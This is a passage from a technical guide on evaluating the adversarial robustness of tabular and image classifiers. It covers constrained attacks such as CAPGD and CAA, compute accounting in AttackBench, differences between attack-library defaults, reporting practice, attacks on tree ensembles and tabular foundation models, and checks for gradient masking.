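AutoAttack also has no way to express rules such as "the number of open accounts cannot exceed the total number of accounts". Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, adapted APGD to tables with such rules. They tested it on four datasets:

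| Dataset | Task | Features | Rules linking features |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Detect phishing links | 63 | 14 |
| LCLD | Predict loan repayment | 47 after encoding | 10 |
| WiDS | Predict survival in intensive care | 186 | 30 |
| CTU | Detect botnet traffic | 756 | 360 |

They trained five neural-network architectures on each: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. The perturbation budget was an L2 ε of 0.5. They attacked only correctly classified rows from the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing links, and counted any perturbed row that broke a rule as a failed attack.

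Their starting point was an older attack, Constrained PGD (CPGD), which turns each rule into a penalty and subtracts the penalties from the loss. If a loan's term must be 36 or 60 months, for example, the combined penalty for the term and the account rule is

min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts)

A row with a 40-month term, 12 open accounts and 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 4 for the term plus 2 for the accounts, or 6 in total. The penalty is zero only when the row satisfies both rules. The published formula weights every penalty equally, so units matter here as well. A $500 violation would far outweigh a violation of two accounts unless the features are scaled first.

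### Why CPGD barely moved

On the URL data, CPGD lowered TabTransformer's accuracy only from 93.6% to 91.9%. The new attack, CAPGD, lowered it to 10.9%. CPGD's step schedule goes a long way toward explaining the difference. At iteration k of K, the step size is

ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋)

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The appendix gives CPGD 10 iterations, so ⌊10/7⌋ is 1 and the step shrinks tenfold every time. Counting from k = 0, the steps add up to

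0.1ε + 0.01ε + 0.001ε + … ≈ 0.11ε

CPGD starts from the clean row, so if its gradients have length 1, these steps can move it at most about 0.056, a ninth of the nominal budget of 0.5. Reaching the edge of the ball would take about 63 iterations even in a straight line.

The published update doesn't normalise the gradient. If the software doesn't either, the distance CPGD moves the input varies from model to model, for the reason given in the section on PGD. In either case, CPGD's 91.9% is weak evidence about robustness at ε = 0.5.

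CAPGD starts with a step of 2ε and uses APGD's checkpoints, halving rule and momentum, but its published algorithm leaves out the return to the best point. It runs once from the clean row and once from a random point, and repairs the row after each step. The repair recalculates any feature that must equal a formula of other features, such as a monthly rate that must equal a total divided by a number of months.

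Simonetto and colleagues removed these changes one at a time. The table shows robust accuracy, so a higher figure means a weaker attack.

| Attack | URL, TabTransformer | WiDS, TabNet | LCLD, TabNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.6% | 79.7% | 67.4% |
| CPGD | 91.9% | 76.0% | 67.4% |
| CAPGD | 10.9% | 10.2% | 6.3% |
| CAPGD without adaptive steps | 34.6% | 42.3% | 7.3% |
| CAPGD without repair | 10.9% | 10.1% | 30.4% |
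| CAPGD without the clean start | 11.8% | 20.7% | 33.1% |
| CAPGD without the random start | 12.6% | 17.5% | 10.8% |

The adaptive step size matters most in the first two columns. On the loan data, the repair and the clean start matter far more, perhaps because a random start breaks rules that are hard to satisfy again during the search.

Even without adaptive steps, CAPGD left only 34.6% on the URL data, 57 points below CPGD. The paper doesn't give the fixed step size used in that test, and it has no test without momentum, so the ablation can't fully explain these 57 points. Repair and the choice of starting point each made less than two points of difference there, which leaves a longer reach as the likeliest cause. (The two starts can partly stand in for each other, so removing one at a time may understate what they contribute together.)

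### When the rules stop the gradient

On the CTU data, CAPGD broke no rows on any of the five models. Simonetto and colleagues also ran MOEVA, a genetic algorithm that needs no gradients, so their results show whether CAPGD's failure means the models are robust. MOEVA keeps a population of altered rows, combines and mutates them, and selects those that do best on misclassification, distance and the rules. By default it produces 100 new rows in each of 100 generations. Their combined attack, CAA, runs CAPGD first and then runs MOEVA on the rows CAPGD did not break.

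| CTU model | Clean | CAPGD alone | CAA, 100 generations | CAA, 200 | CAA, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 6.0% | 0.2% |
| STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At the default setting, RLN seems 53 points more robust than VIME, but the robustness of both models falls to zero when the attack runs for ten times as many generations. CAPGD's failure on these models and most of RLN's apparent lead were due to limits of the attack's search.

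TabTransformer and STG may really be robust, or MOEVA may be failing on them too. STG's robust accuracy was still 95.3% with an ε of 5, ten times the standard budget. STG could stay this accurate if it relies on the 324 features that an attacker can't change, but a failed attack would produce the same result.

To find out what stopped CAPGD, the gradient attack, Simonetto and colleagues removed groups of rules. With only the 34 rules that limit packets to 1,500 bytes, CAPGD reduced robust accuracy to 0% for VIME and 31.4% for TabNet. With only the rule that requires two sums over 90 features to be equal, it did not succeed against any model. A penalty pushes the two sums toward each other but almost never makes them exactly equal, and CAPGD's repair works only when one side of the equation is a single feature. The number of rules also matters. TabNet's robust accuracy was 43.0% with a random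 10% of the 324 rules that put traffic statistics in order, and 95.3% with all of them.

A gradient attack can still work when a rule requires two sums of features to be equal. The evaluator can solve the rule for one changeable feature and calculate that feature from the others inside the model's first layer. The gradient then includes the effect of the other features on the calculated one, and the row satisfies the rule at every step. The attack still has to check that the calculated feature stays within its own range and budget.

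### Running CAA and reading its results

CAPGD is worth running first because it is much faster. For TabTransformer on the URL data, CAPGD took about 1 second, compared with 17 for CAA and 75 for MOEVA. Across all the models, CAPGD broke 477 rows that the search attacks missed, and MOEVA broke 953 that no other attack broke.

Running MOEVA for more generations doesn't always strengthen the attack. For TabTransformer on the loan data, robust accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% with 100 generations to 10.5% with 1,000. MOEVA has to discard some rows in each generation, and apparently some of those were successful. Making the population ten times as large fixed this but took 3.4 times as long. Saving every valid adversarial row as soon as it appears would take less time. Robust accuracy should also never rise with ε, but under CAA it rose for STG on the loan data, from 38.5% at ε = 1 to 48.9%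 at ε = 5.

These faults also affect conclusions about defences. Adversarial training raised VIME's robust accuracy on CTU from 40.8% to 94.0%, but both figures come from attacks with 100 generations, which was far too few for the undefended model. Repeating the test with 1,000 generations would be much more informative. On the loan data, adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy from 7.9% to 70.3%. This gain is more believable because the undefended model scored at most 11% with either number of generations.

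A few defended models scored exactly 100% under attack, including TabNet on both CTU and WiDS when training added synthetic rows. Since the attacks start only from rows in one class, a model that labels all traffic as botnet traffic would also score 100%. Evaluators who attack a single class should also report the model's clean accuracy on the other class.

*TabularBench*, the same team's benchmark, applies CAA to more than 200 models. If real attackers have to follow the rules, AutoAttack is the wrong test for ranking models with standard training, even with its ranges and losses corrected, given the benchmark's finding about attacks that ignore the rules (see the section on epsilon). AutoAttack remains useful where inputs have few rules beyond their ranges, as with many sensor readings and audio recordings.

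## Counting computation and controlling for software differences

On a ten-class model, one DeepFool iteration can take five times as much computation as one PGD iteration. Both start with a forward pass, which computes the logits. PGD then makes one backward pass, while DeepFool makes nine, one for the boundary with each wrong class. An evaluator who allows every attack 100 iterations therefore gives PGD 200 passes and DeepFool 1,000. Carlini-Wagner gets 1,800 if its search over c runs for nine rounds of 100 iterations each.

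The table shows the maximum number of passes each attack can make on one row of data, written as forward + backward. The Carlini-Wagner count uses the limits set in *l2_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), which are nine rounds of up to 10,000 steps. For two classes, AutoAttack is the reduced version from the previous section, with one APGD run, one FAB run and Square Attack.

| Attack | Settings | Two classes | Ten classes |
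|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| PGD | 10 steps, one run | 10 + 10 = 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| PGD | 10 steps, five runs | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| DeepFool | 50 steps, all classes | 50 + 50 = 100 | 50 + 450 = 500 |
| AutoAttack | 100 steps per gradient run | 5,200 + 200 = 5,400 | 6,900 + 1,900 = 8,800 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 9 rounds of 10,000 steps | 90,000 + 90,000 = 180,000 | 90,000 + 90,000 = 180,000 |

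These totals exclude the forward pass that checks each run's final point. They include only one forward and one backward pass per FAB step, though some software uses more.

The average number of passes per row can be much lower than the maximum, because AutoAttack stops attacking each row once it succeeds. Suppose its first APGD run breaks 90% of the rows of a weak ten-class model and no later attack breaks the rest. The average is then at most 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 8,800 = 1,060 passes per row. If the first run breaks only 40% of a stronger model's rows, the average can reach 5,360. Because the attack settings are the same in both cases, a report needs to include both the maximum and the average.

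### Passes, seconds and arithmetic operations

Passes are the easiest unit to compare across laboratories, because they don't depend on the hardware. They should be counted per row, so a single call to the model with 128 rows is 128 forward passes. Pass counts leave out work done outside the model, such as checking and repairing rows. For the botnet data, which has 360 rules, that work could well take longer than running a small network.

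Wall-clock time includes that work, but it also depends on the software. Cinà and colleagues timed two very similar L-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, BIM from the Foolbox library and PGD from the AdvLib library. Each used about 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes per image, yet BIM took 692 seconds and PGD took 282. With one image per batch instead of 128, the times were 10.2 and 10.0 seconds, so the gap came from how the software handled batches. This is probably because the benchmark's search over budgets needs a separate ε for each image in a batch, and only AdvLib supports that.

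Counting arithmetic operations accounts for the size of the model. In a fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs, a forward pass takes about 2nm operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. Computing the gradient with respect to the inputs takes about 2nm more. The gradient with respect to the weights takes another 2nm, but it is needed only for training, not for an attack. A backward pass therefore takes about as many operations as a forward pass if the evaluator switches off the weight gradients, and about twice as many otherwise.

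For small models, the operation count is a poor guide to running time. A network with 30 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and two outputs has 6,144 weights, so 1,000 gradient evaluations take about 25 million operations. A graphics processor could in theory do that in microseconds, but the attack probably takes closer to a second because its steps run one after another and each has a fixed overhead. Restarts can run side by side in one batch, so twenty PGD runs of 50 steps may finish in about the time of one. A single run of 1,000 steps takes 20 times as long, although the two approaches each use 2,000 forward and backward passes in total.

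Passes are the best main unit for comparing attacks on one model, and reporting seconds as well helps anyone planning a test. Operation counts matter more when the models differ in size. The next section covers rankings that account for computation.

### How AttackBench equalises cost

Cinà and colleagues tested 20 attacks in 102 implementations, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 models and 35 on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 passes per image, which is 1,000 gradient evaluations.

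To enforce the cap without editing anyone's code, they put a wrapper around the model that counts the passes. Once an image reaches the cap, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack can keep running but gets no new information. The wrapper also saves the best adversarial example found so far, in case the attack returns a worse one. A similar wrapper would work for any differentiable model.

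Fixed-budget attacks don't return a minimum distance, so the benchmark searches for one by running them at up to ten values of ε. Under L-infinity, it starts at 1/255 and doubles ε after each failure or halves it after each success until one value fails and another succeeds, then bisects between them. For example, if an image needs a change of 3.3 brightness levels, the attack fails at 1 and 2 levels and succeeds at 4. The remaining seven runs narrow the gap from 2 levels to about 0.016. All ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each has about 100 steps.

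The starting value of 1/255 doesn't suit other data. If a standardised table row has a true distance of 0.40, the search fails seven times before it succeeds at 128/255, about 0.50. With only two runs left, the recorded distance is about 0.44, 10% too large. As with DDN, the median distance from a pilot run is a better starting point.

### The optimality score

The benchmark scores each attack by comparing its robustness curve with the best curve that all the attacks produce together. For each image, the combined curve uses the shortest distance that any attack found. The score for one model is:

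optimality = (ρε₀ − Aᵢ) / (ρε₀ − A*)

Here ρ is the model's clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest ε at which the combined attacks leave no image correctly classified. Aᵢ is the area under the attack's own curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the combined curve. The rectangle ρε₀ is the area an attack would leave if it never succeeded. (The printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ, but the accompanying text makes clear that it means clean accuracy.)

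If ρ is 0.9, ε₀ is 0.5, Aᵢ is 0.20 and A* is 0.15, the optimality is (0.45 − 0.20)/(0.45 − 0.15), or 83%. An attack that matches the shortest known distance on every image scores 100%, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0%. The global optimality is the average of these scores over the models, and it determines the attacks' ranking.

An attack can score 100% without finding the true minimum, because every attack in the benchmark may have missed the same examples. High scores are even weaker evidence when the comparison includes only three or four attacks.

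Outliers can also inflate the score, and tables with long-tailed columns may make this worse. Suppose one row in 1,000 has a distance of 5, and every attack finds that distance. In the example above, ε₀ rises from 0.5 to 5, and the attack's score rises from 83% to about 99%, although it does no better on any other row. If fixed features make some row impossible to break, ε₀ is infinite and the score is undefined. A fixed upper limit avoids both problems, as it does for the area under the curve.

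### Which attacks came out ahead

The table lists the leading attacks and their global optimality on CIFAR-10. The L0 norm is the number of features an attack changes. PDPGD and σ-zero are newer minimum-norm attacks, and targeted APGD is the version in AutoAttack.

| Norm | Leader on CIFAR-10 | Some close or notable rivals | Leader on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6% | APGD, 97.5%; BIM, 94.6% | Targeted APGD |
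| L2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9%; targeted APGD, 92.2%; FMN, 90.8% | DDN |
| L1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD, 90.9% | APGD |
| L0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | FMN, 85.3% | σ-zero |

The older attacks did much worse. FGSM scored 62.9% under L-infinity, and Foolbox's DeepFool scored 40.6% under L2. Carlini-Wagner scored 62.5% under L-infinity, but its settings had to be reduced to fit the cap of 2,000 passes. At its usual 10,000 steps per round, it would have reached that cap a tenth of the way through the first round. The ranking therefore shows which attacks do best with 2,000 passes, and Carlini-Wagner might rank higher with more.

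None of the first-place attacks used a fixed step size, which Cinà and colleagues take as confirmation that shrinking the step during the search helps. The evidence is weaker than they suggest, because the first-place attacks differ from the others in many other ways, and BIM and PGD, which use a fixed step size, both made the top five for L-infinity on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the leading attacks also normalise or project the gradient, which fits the argument for normalising in the section on PGD.

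All nine models are image classifiers, so the ranking is only a guide to which attacks to try first on tabular or audio data. Cinà and colleagues published the final paper in April 2025 and said they would keep updating the benchmark. The AttackBench project page lists the same nine models and 102 implementations. The paper and the page both give a total of 815 experiments, but the runs the paper describes add up to 650.

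### When the same attack gives different results

The choice of software can matter far more than the choice among the leading attacks. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module (ART) runs APGD from five random starts by default, while the original code uses one. On CIFAR-10 under L1, the original code scored 90.9% and the ART version about 26%.

More restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the passes allowed under the cap. At 100 steps per run, five starts take 1,000 passes for a single ε, so the search could try two values of ε instead of ten, and it often stopped before reaching the smaller ones. ART's version scored low because these defaults suit this test badly, and it might do well without a cap.

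On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy loss and AdvLib's version used the DLR loss. This difference may well explain the gap, but they don't report a test that changed only the loss, and the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10 under L2.

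Implementations can also differ in how much computation each step takes. Some versions of FAB and Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two backward passes. Subtracting the logits first gives the same result with one. In the CIFAR-10 tests under L2, ART's DeepFool used about five backward passes for every forward pass, while Foolbox's used one.

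Evaluators can catch such differences by running the same settings through several libraries. SecML-Torch's *Source code for secmlt.adv.evasion.pgd* makes this fairly easy for PGD, because it can call Foolbox's code, AdvLib's or its own. If the results differ by more than random starts can explain, at least one version is doing something the evaluator doesn't expect.

### Default settings in three libraries

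The defaults below come from the documentation of ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks. As before, α is the step size.

| Attack | ART | Foolbox | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 0.3 | No default ε | ε = 8/255 |
| BIM | ε = 0.3, α = 0.1, 100 steps | α = ε/5, 10 steps | ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, 10 steps |
| PGD, L-infinity | ε = 0.3, α = 0.1, 100 steps, no random start | α = ε/30, 40 steps, random start | ε = 8/255, α = 2/255, 10 steps, random start |
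| PGD, L2 | As for L-infinity | α = ε/40, 50 steps, random start | ε = 1, α = 0.2, 10 steps, random start |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 10 rounds of 10 steps, c starts at 0.01 | 9 rounds of 10,000 steps, c starts at 0.001 | 50 steps, c fixed at 1 |
| DeepFool | 100 steps, overshoot 0.000001, 10 classes | 50 steps, overshoot 0.02, 10 classes | 50 steps, overshoot 0.02 |
| AutoAttack | ε = 0.3; PGD, two versions of APGD, DeepFool, Square Attack | Not listed | ε = 8/255, standard version, 10 classes |

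ART and Torchattacks set α as an absolute number, so changing ε alone can weaken the attack. If an ART user lowers ε to 0.03 and leaves α at 0.1, each L-infinity step is more than three times ε, and PGD can only jump between the ends of each feature's allowed range. If a Torchattacks user raises ε to 0.1, ten steps of 2/255 add up to only 0.078. From random starts, PGD then achieves about 63% of the possible margin drop on a linear model, by the formula in the section on PGD. Foolbox avoids both problems by scaling α with ε. But its L-infinity PGD defaults are the MNIST settings of Mądry and colleagues, whose steps are too short in total to cross the ball.

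With ART's defaults, L-infinity PGD has no random start and uses the same ε, step size and number of steps as BIM. A paper that lists them as separate attacks may be reporting the same attack twice.

For Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox allows 1,800 times as many steps as Torchattacks. Torchattacks also omits the search over c because, according to its documentation, the search would take too long. The linear applicant in the section on Carlini-Wagner needed a c of at least 1.67, so Torchattacks' default of 1 would fail on that applicant regardless of the number of steps.

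ART calls DeepFool's overshoot "epsilon". Anyone who sets it to 0.1 to limit the perturbation will instead lengthen every perturbation by 10%. The default of one part in a million can be too small. On a change of 0.12 it adds about 0.0000001, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers near 1, so rounding may put the row back on the correct side of the boundary.

ART's AutoAttack replaces FAB with DeepFool and runs only untargeted attacks by default, so its results are not comparable with those of Croce and Hein's ensemble of the same name.

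Defaults also change between versions. An older release of Foolbox ran DDN for 10 steps, while the current one runs it for 100. If the perturbation starts at length 1 and shrinks by 5% per step, it is still about 0.6 after ten steps. On a table where the true distances are around 0.2, the old default would have made every model look about three times as robust as it was. The *Gradient-based attacks* page from an older version of Foolbox describes an optional search over ε and step size, with 20 rounds by default. The current iterative attacks have no such option, so attacks with the same name can also require very different amounts of computation.

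### Equal cost, default settings or equal tuning

Giving every attack the same maximum number of passes shows which is most successful with that much computation, but the result depends on the cap. DeepFool may lead at 100 passes, before Carlini-Wagner has finished its first round, and trail at 100,000. Testing at several caps, such as 200, 2,000 and 20,000 passes, shows whether the order changes. Attacks with the same cap can still use different amounts of computation. FGSM used only about 60 passes per image in the benchmark's L-infinity test, because repeating one step at more values of ε soon stops helping.

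Default settings make sense for testing software because many users run them and nobody can accuse the evaluator of favouring one attack. Cinà and colleagues combined them with a cap for most attacks. But defaults are a poor basis for comparing attacks on non-image data. An ε of 8/255 and a learning rate of 0.01 suit values between 0 and 1, so a comparison on standardised income would mostly show which attack's defaults happened to suit that scale.

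Tuning each attack with equal effort removes much of that accidental difference. The evaluator gives each attack the same number of tuning trials on rows kept separate from the test rows, then runs the best settings on the test rows. The comparison still isn't perfectly equal, because 32 trials explore an attack with one setting far more thoroughly than an attack with six. The search ranges also matter, since an evaluator can search sensible step sizes for an attack they favour and unsuitable ones for another.

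The evaluator should also report the computation used for tuning. If 32 trials each attack 200 rows with 200 passes per row, tuning takes 1.28 million passes. With 1,000 test rows, this adds 1,280 passes per row, more than six times as many as the final attack uses, but with 100,000 test rows it adds only about 13.

For non-image data, the fairest approach seems to be to tune each attack equally and then cap their computation equally, with a run at default settings to check for software differences. When the aim is to compare models, these rules should not limit the search, and each attack should run to convergence.

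### What to report

Another team should be able to repeat the evaluation without guessing any setting. "PGD with default parameters" isn't enough, since it could mean 10, 40 or 100 steps in the libraries above. Even the documentation can be unclear: the Torchattacks page gives AutoAttack's default ε as 8/255 in one place and 0.3 in another. A complete report includes:

- the exact model weights, preprocessing code and test rows, with clean accuracy on those rows;
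- the norm, ε in raw units, the scaler's constants, valid ranges, fixed features and any rules that link features;
- the library, its version number and any changes to its code;
- every search setting as a number, including those left at their defaults: loss, step size or learning rate, steps, starting points, restarts, random seeds, early stopping, the search over c, κ and overshoot;
- whether the attack returned its best example or its last, and whether the evaluator checked the label, norm and validity of each returned row outside the attack library;
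- forward and backward passes per row, as an average and a maximum, with any cap;
- running time, hardware, batch size and numerical precision;
- the number of tuning trials, the ranges searched and the rows used for tuning;
- for each row and attack, whether the attack succeeded and the smallest distance it found.

Readers can use the row-level results to redraw the robustness curves, combine the attacks or add a new one without repeating the old runs. Cinà and colleagues identify each image by a hash, a short code computed from its contents, so other teams can check that they have the same test data without receiving a copy. For tables, teams must agree on the column order and number format before hashing, because storing 0.1 in 32 bits instead of 64 changes the row's hash. Hashing is also not enough to protect private records, because if a row has only a few possible values, someone could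 hash every combination and find the match. Random row numbers are safer for sensitive data.

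## Comparing different kinds of model

An attack that works well on one kind of model can fail on another and make that model look robust. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked nine models with the same default settings. One was TabICL, a tabular foundation model, which needs no training on a new table because it takes the table's labelled rows as input along with the row to classify. On the phishing-link data, TabICL kept 82.9% accuracy under CAPGD, the gradient attack for tables, which was the highest of the seven models that CAPGD could attack. Under CAA, which runs CAPGD and then the search attack MOEVA, TabICL's accuracy fell to 20.2%, the fourth highest of those seven. Examples built to fool a different model, RLN, reduced TabICL's accuracy to 17.5%.

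### How architecture can weaken a search

Large logits can make the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero (see the section on PGD). They can also stall attacks that use no gradients. Suppose a two-class model's logit for the correct class is 20 higher than the other logit, and a change to the row cuts this lead to 18. In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in both cases, so an attack that uses this probability as its objective can't detect that the change helped.

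*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of problem in text classifiers. Models with badly miscalibrated probabilities, whether by design or by accident, masked their gradients and looked more robust than they were. The remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant. Dividing by 10 turns logit leads of 20 and 18 into 2 and 1.8, with probabilities of 0.88 and 0.86.

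Temperature scaling doesn't help if the gradient vanishes inside the network. A recurrent network reads a series one step at a time, so the gradient for an early reading passes back through every later step. If each step shrinks it by 10%, the gradient for a reading 128 steps back is about a millionth of its original size. An L2 step then mostly changes the latest readings. The tiny gradient may be correct, because the early reading may not matter. But recurrent networks often contain gates that are almost shut at the current input and would open after a larger change, so sign steps and different starting points are also worth trying.

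Attention layers have a similar weakness. They weight their inputs with a softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to 1. If one of two inputs scores 20 higher than the other, the lower-scoring input gets a weight of about two billionths, and almost no gradient passes through the scores. The evaluator can calculate gradients on a copy of the model with smaller attention scores, then test each resulting input on the original.

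When inputs are discretised, the gradient is zero almost everywhere. If a pipeline groups ages into ten-year bands, changing an age from 35 to 36 doesn't change the model's output. A common workaround keeps the bands in the forward pass and uses the slope of a smooth function in the backward pass. Networks with binary weights and activations have this problem in every layer. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) attacked these networks with a combinatorial search instead of gradients, and the search changed their outputs more than FGSM did on average.

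Training can also create the problem. Tramèr and Boneh studied an MNIST model trained only against L-infinity attacks, which also seemed to resist gradient attacks in L1 and L2. Its first layer learned filters of the form max(0, a(x − ε)), where ε was the training budget of 0.3. Most MNIST pixels are 0, and an L-infinity attack can raise them only to 0.3, so most of these filters stay off. An L2 attack with a budget of 2 can raise a pixel to 1 and turn its filter on, but the filter's gradient is zero when the pixel is 0, so it doesn't guide the attack toward this change.

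Attacks without gradients exposed the weakness, which the gradient attacks had missed even with 100 steps and 40 restarts. In the worst case over all the attacks, the model's accuracy was 91.1% under L-infinity but only 12.1% under L1 and 11.3% under L2. Many table columns, such as missed payments, are also mostly zero, so a tabular model trained against L-infinity attacks might learn similar filters.

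### Tree ensembles

Neural networks rarely outperform boosted trees on tabular data, so many comparisons need to include both. A decision tree sends each row to a leaf by comparing features with thresholds, and an ensemble adds the scores of the leaves the row reaches. The prediction is constant within each box-shaped region and jumps at the edges, so PGD has no gradient to follow.

For a single tree, the exact distance is easy to calculate. Suppose a tree rejects an applicant with a scaled income of 0.20 and a debt ratio of 0.50, and one approving leaf requires an income above 0.35 and a debt ratio of at most 0.45. That leaf is 0.15 away in L-infinity and 0.158 in L2. The exact distance in each norm is the smallest distance to any approving leaf.

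Ensembles are much harder, because a row reaches one leaf in every tree. The leaf-tuple attack in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) starts from a row that already fools the ensemble. It changes the leaf in one tree at a time, moving to the nearest point that reaches the new combination of leaves, as long as this brings the row closer to the original. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh compared the attack with an exact solver and three black-box attacks on a boosted MNIST model with 200 trees per class.

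| Method | L-infinity distance relative to the exact one | Seconds per input |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 1 | 375 |
| Leaf-tuple attack | 2.07 | 0.24 |
| Cube | 4 | 4.42 |
| HSJA | 8.36 | 1.8 |
| SignOPT | 13.93 | 3.7 |

On small neural networks, PGD's distances are typically 10% to 20% too long (see the figures below). An evaluator who attacked this ensemble with SignOPT and a neural network with PGD could therefore overstate the trees' robustness relative to the network's by more than a factor of ten.

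Another way to attack trees is to train a neural network to imitate them and attack the imitation. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, did this for XGBoost (a boosted-tree model), TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL on two network-intrusion datasets, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on the original models. All three models faced the same procedure, but it may not have been equally strong against each. The imitations agreed with the originals on 98% to 99% of clean rows, but the originals were almost always right on these datasets, so any other accurate model would agree with them nearly as often. This agreement is therefore weak evidence that the imitations matched the originals near the decision boundary, where an attack needs them to be accurate.

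### Tuning the attack for each model

Tests by Sheatsley and colleagues show how much the best attack can change from one model to another. They built 576 attacks from every combination of four losses, three ways of weighting features, three norms, four optimisers, an optional random start and an optional tanh variable like the one in Carlini-Wagner. They used three image datasets and four tabular ones with 41 to 58 features each, which covered phishing websites, malware in computer memory and network intrusion (two datasets). They ranked the attacks by how closely each one's robustness curve followed the lowest curve formed by all the attacks together.

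The rankings did not transfer from one norm to another. Under L-infinity, the rankings on the two network-intrusion datasets were almost identical, while CIFAR-10's ranking resembled no other dataset's. A closely related dataset may therefore be a good source of initial settings, but CIFAR-10, where many default settings come from, is not.

Attack rankings also changed with how the model was trained. On MNIST under L2, the ten best attacks on the ordinary model had a median rank of 445th out of 576 on the adversarially trained one. On the malware data, leaving out the random start gave the better attack in 90% of comparisons on adversarially trained models, compared with about 55% on ordinary ones.

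The form of the update is also worth tuning. Under an L2 budget, L-infinity-style updates, which use only the gradient's sign, beat L2-style updates in 21 of 42 significant tests. Some of these tests also counted computing time against the attacker. An evaluator with an L2 threat model should try both kinds of update and keep the result within the L2 ball. The tanh change of variables made attacks worse in all 86 significant tests.

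A fair comparison can therefore use the following procedure:

1. Fix the threat model in raw units, and use the same test rows for every model.
2. Choose a gradient attack, a minimum-norm attack and an attack that needs no gradients. For tree ensembles, add one that uses the trees' structure.
3. On separate rows, give every model the same number of tuning trials, for example 32 per attack. Search over the loss, temperature, form of update, starting point and step size, with the step size as a fraction of ε.
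4. Run each model's best settings on the test rows.
5. Test every adversarial example found for one model on all the others.
6. Count a row as broken if any allowed perturbation from any of these runs fools the model.

Counting only the inputs that a model classifies correctly under every attack can lower its score noticeably. The MNIST model that Tramèr and Boneh trained against all three norms had 71.7% accuracy under L-infinity attacks, 62.6% under L1 and 56.0% under L2, but it classified only 52.4% of inputs correctly under all three.

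The equal allowance is a minimum, because 32 trials may be enough for one model and too few for another. If any model's robust accuracy is still falling after the last trial, the evaluator should extend the search for all of them. Tuning on separate rows reduces computation and gives every model's test rows the same number of attempts.

### Checks for false robustness

An evaluator should run these checks on every model, including those that seem easy to break:

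| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Count rows with a gradient of exactly zero | More than a few | Saturated outputs, rounding or discretised inputs |
| Repeat the attack at several temperatures | Robust accuracy changes | The logit scale affects the search |
| Add random noise of the same size | Noise does as well as the attack | Uninformative gradients, or an ε so large that noise is enough |
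| Run an attack without gradients | It breaks rows that the gradient attack missed | Gradient masking, or rules that block the gradient attack |
| Transfer examples from other models | They do more damage than the direct attack | The direct search gets stuck |
| Use a very large ε | Accuracy levels off well above zero | A failed search, unless fixed features explain it |

The drop in TabICL's accuracy from 82.9% to 20.2% is an example of the fourth warning sign. The rules of the phishing data can't be the whole explanation, because CAPGD cut RLN's accuracy to 11.5% under the same rules. Saturated attention is one possible cause, but Djilani and colleagues didn't test for it. They varied CAPGD's iterations from 5 to 20 and saw little effect, but they measured only the combined attack, in which MOEVA can make up for a weak first stage.

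Transferred examples changed the ranking on the loan data. A random forest kept 27.5% accuracy under direct attack, the second-highest of the nine models, but only 6.5% on examples built against the neural network VIME. Scoring each model by its lowest accuracy on direct or transferred examples moves the forest from second to fifth. This is probably because an attack on VIME can follow its gradient, while a direct attack on the forest has to rely on MOEVA's search.

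The source model must be one the attack can break. Examples built against STG, which resisted most attacks, left RLN with 58.0% accuracy on the loan data, although a direct attack reduced RLN to 0%. If transferred examples fail, the source model may have been a poor choice.

The test with a large ε also raises doubts about some of these results. For both foundation models, robust accuracy on the loan and phishing data hardly fell when ε doubled from 0.5 to 1. Fixed features could cause such a plateau, but on the phishing data at least part of it probably comes from stopping the search too early. Raising MOEVA's iterations from 50 to 200 on that data more than halved both models' robust accuracy, so the default of 100 was probably too few.

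An attack that barely beats random noise isn't necessarily weak. On one dataset, Nassiri and colleagues found that their attack fooled TabICL 35 percentage points more often than noise did at ε = 0.05, but less than one point more often at ε = 0.5. The gap shrank because the larger budget was big enough for noise alone to fool the model almost as often as the attack did.

All of these checks compare one imperfect search with another, and a model can pass them all and still not be robust.

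### Exact answers and the size of the gap

For logistic regression, the exact distance is the margin divided by a norm of the weights, as the section on matching budgets showed. Range limits complicate this only slightly. Under L-infinity, the largest drop in the margin at a given ε is

Σ |wᵢ| × min(ε, rᵢ)

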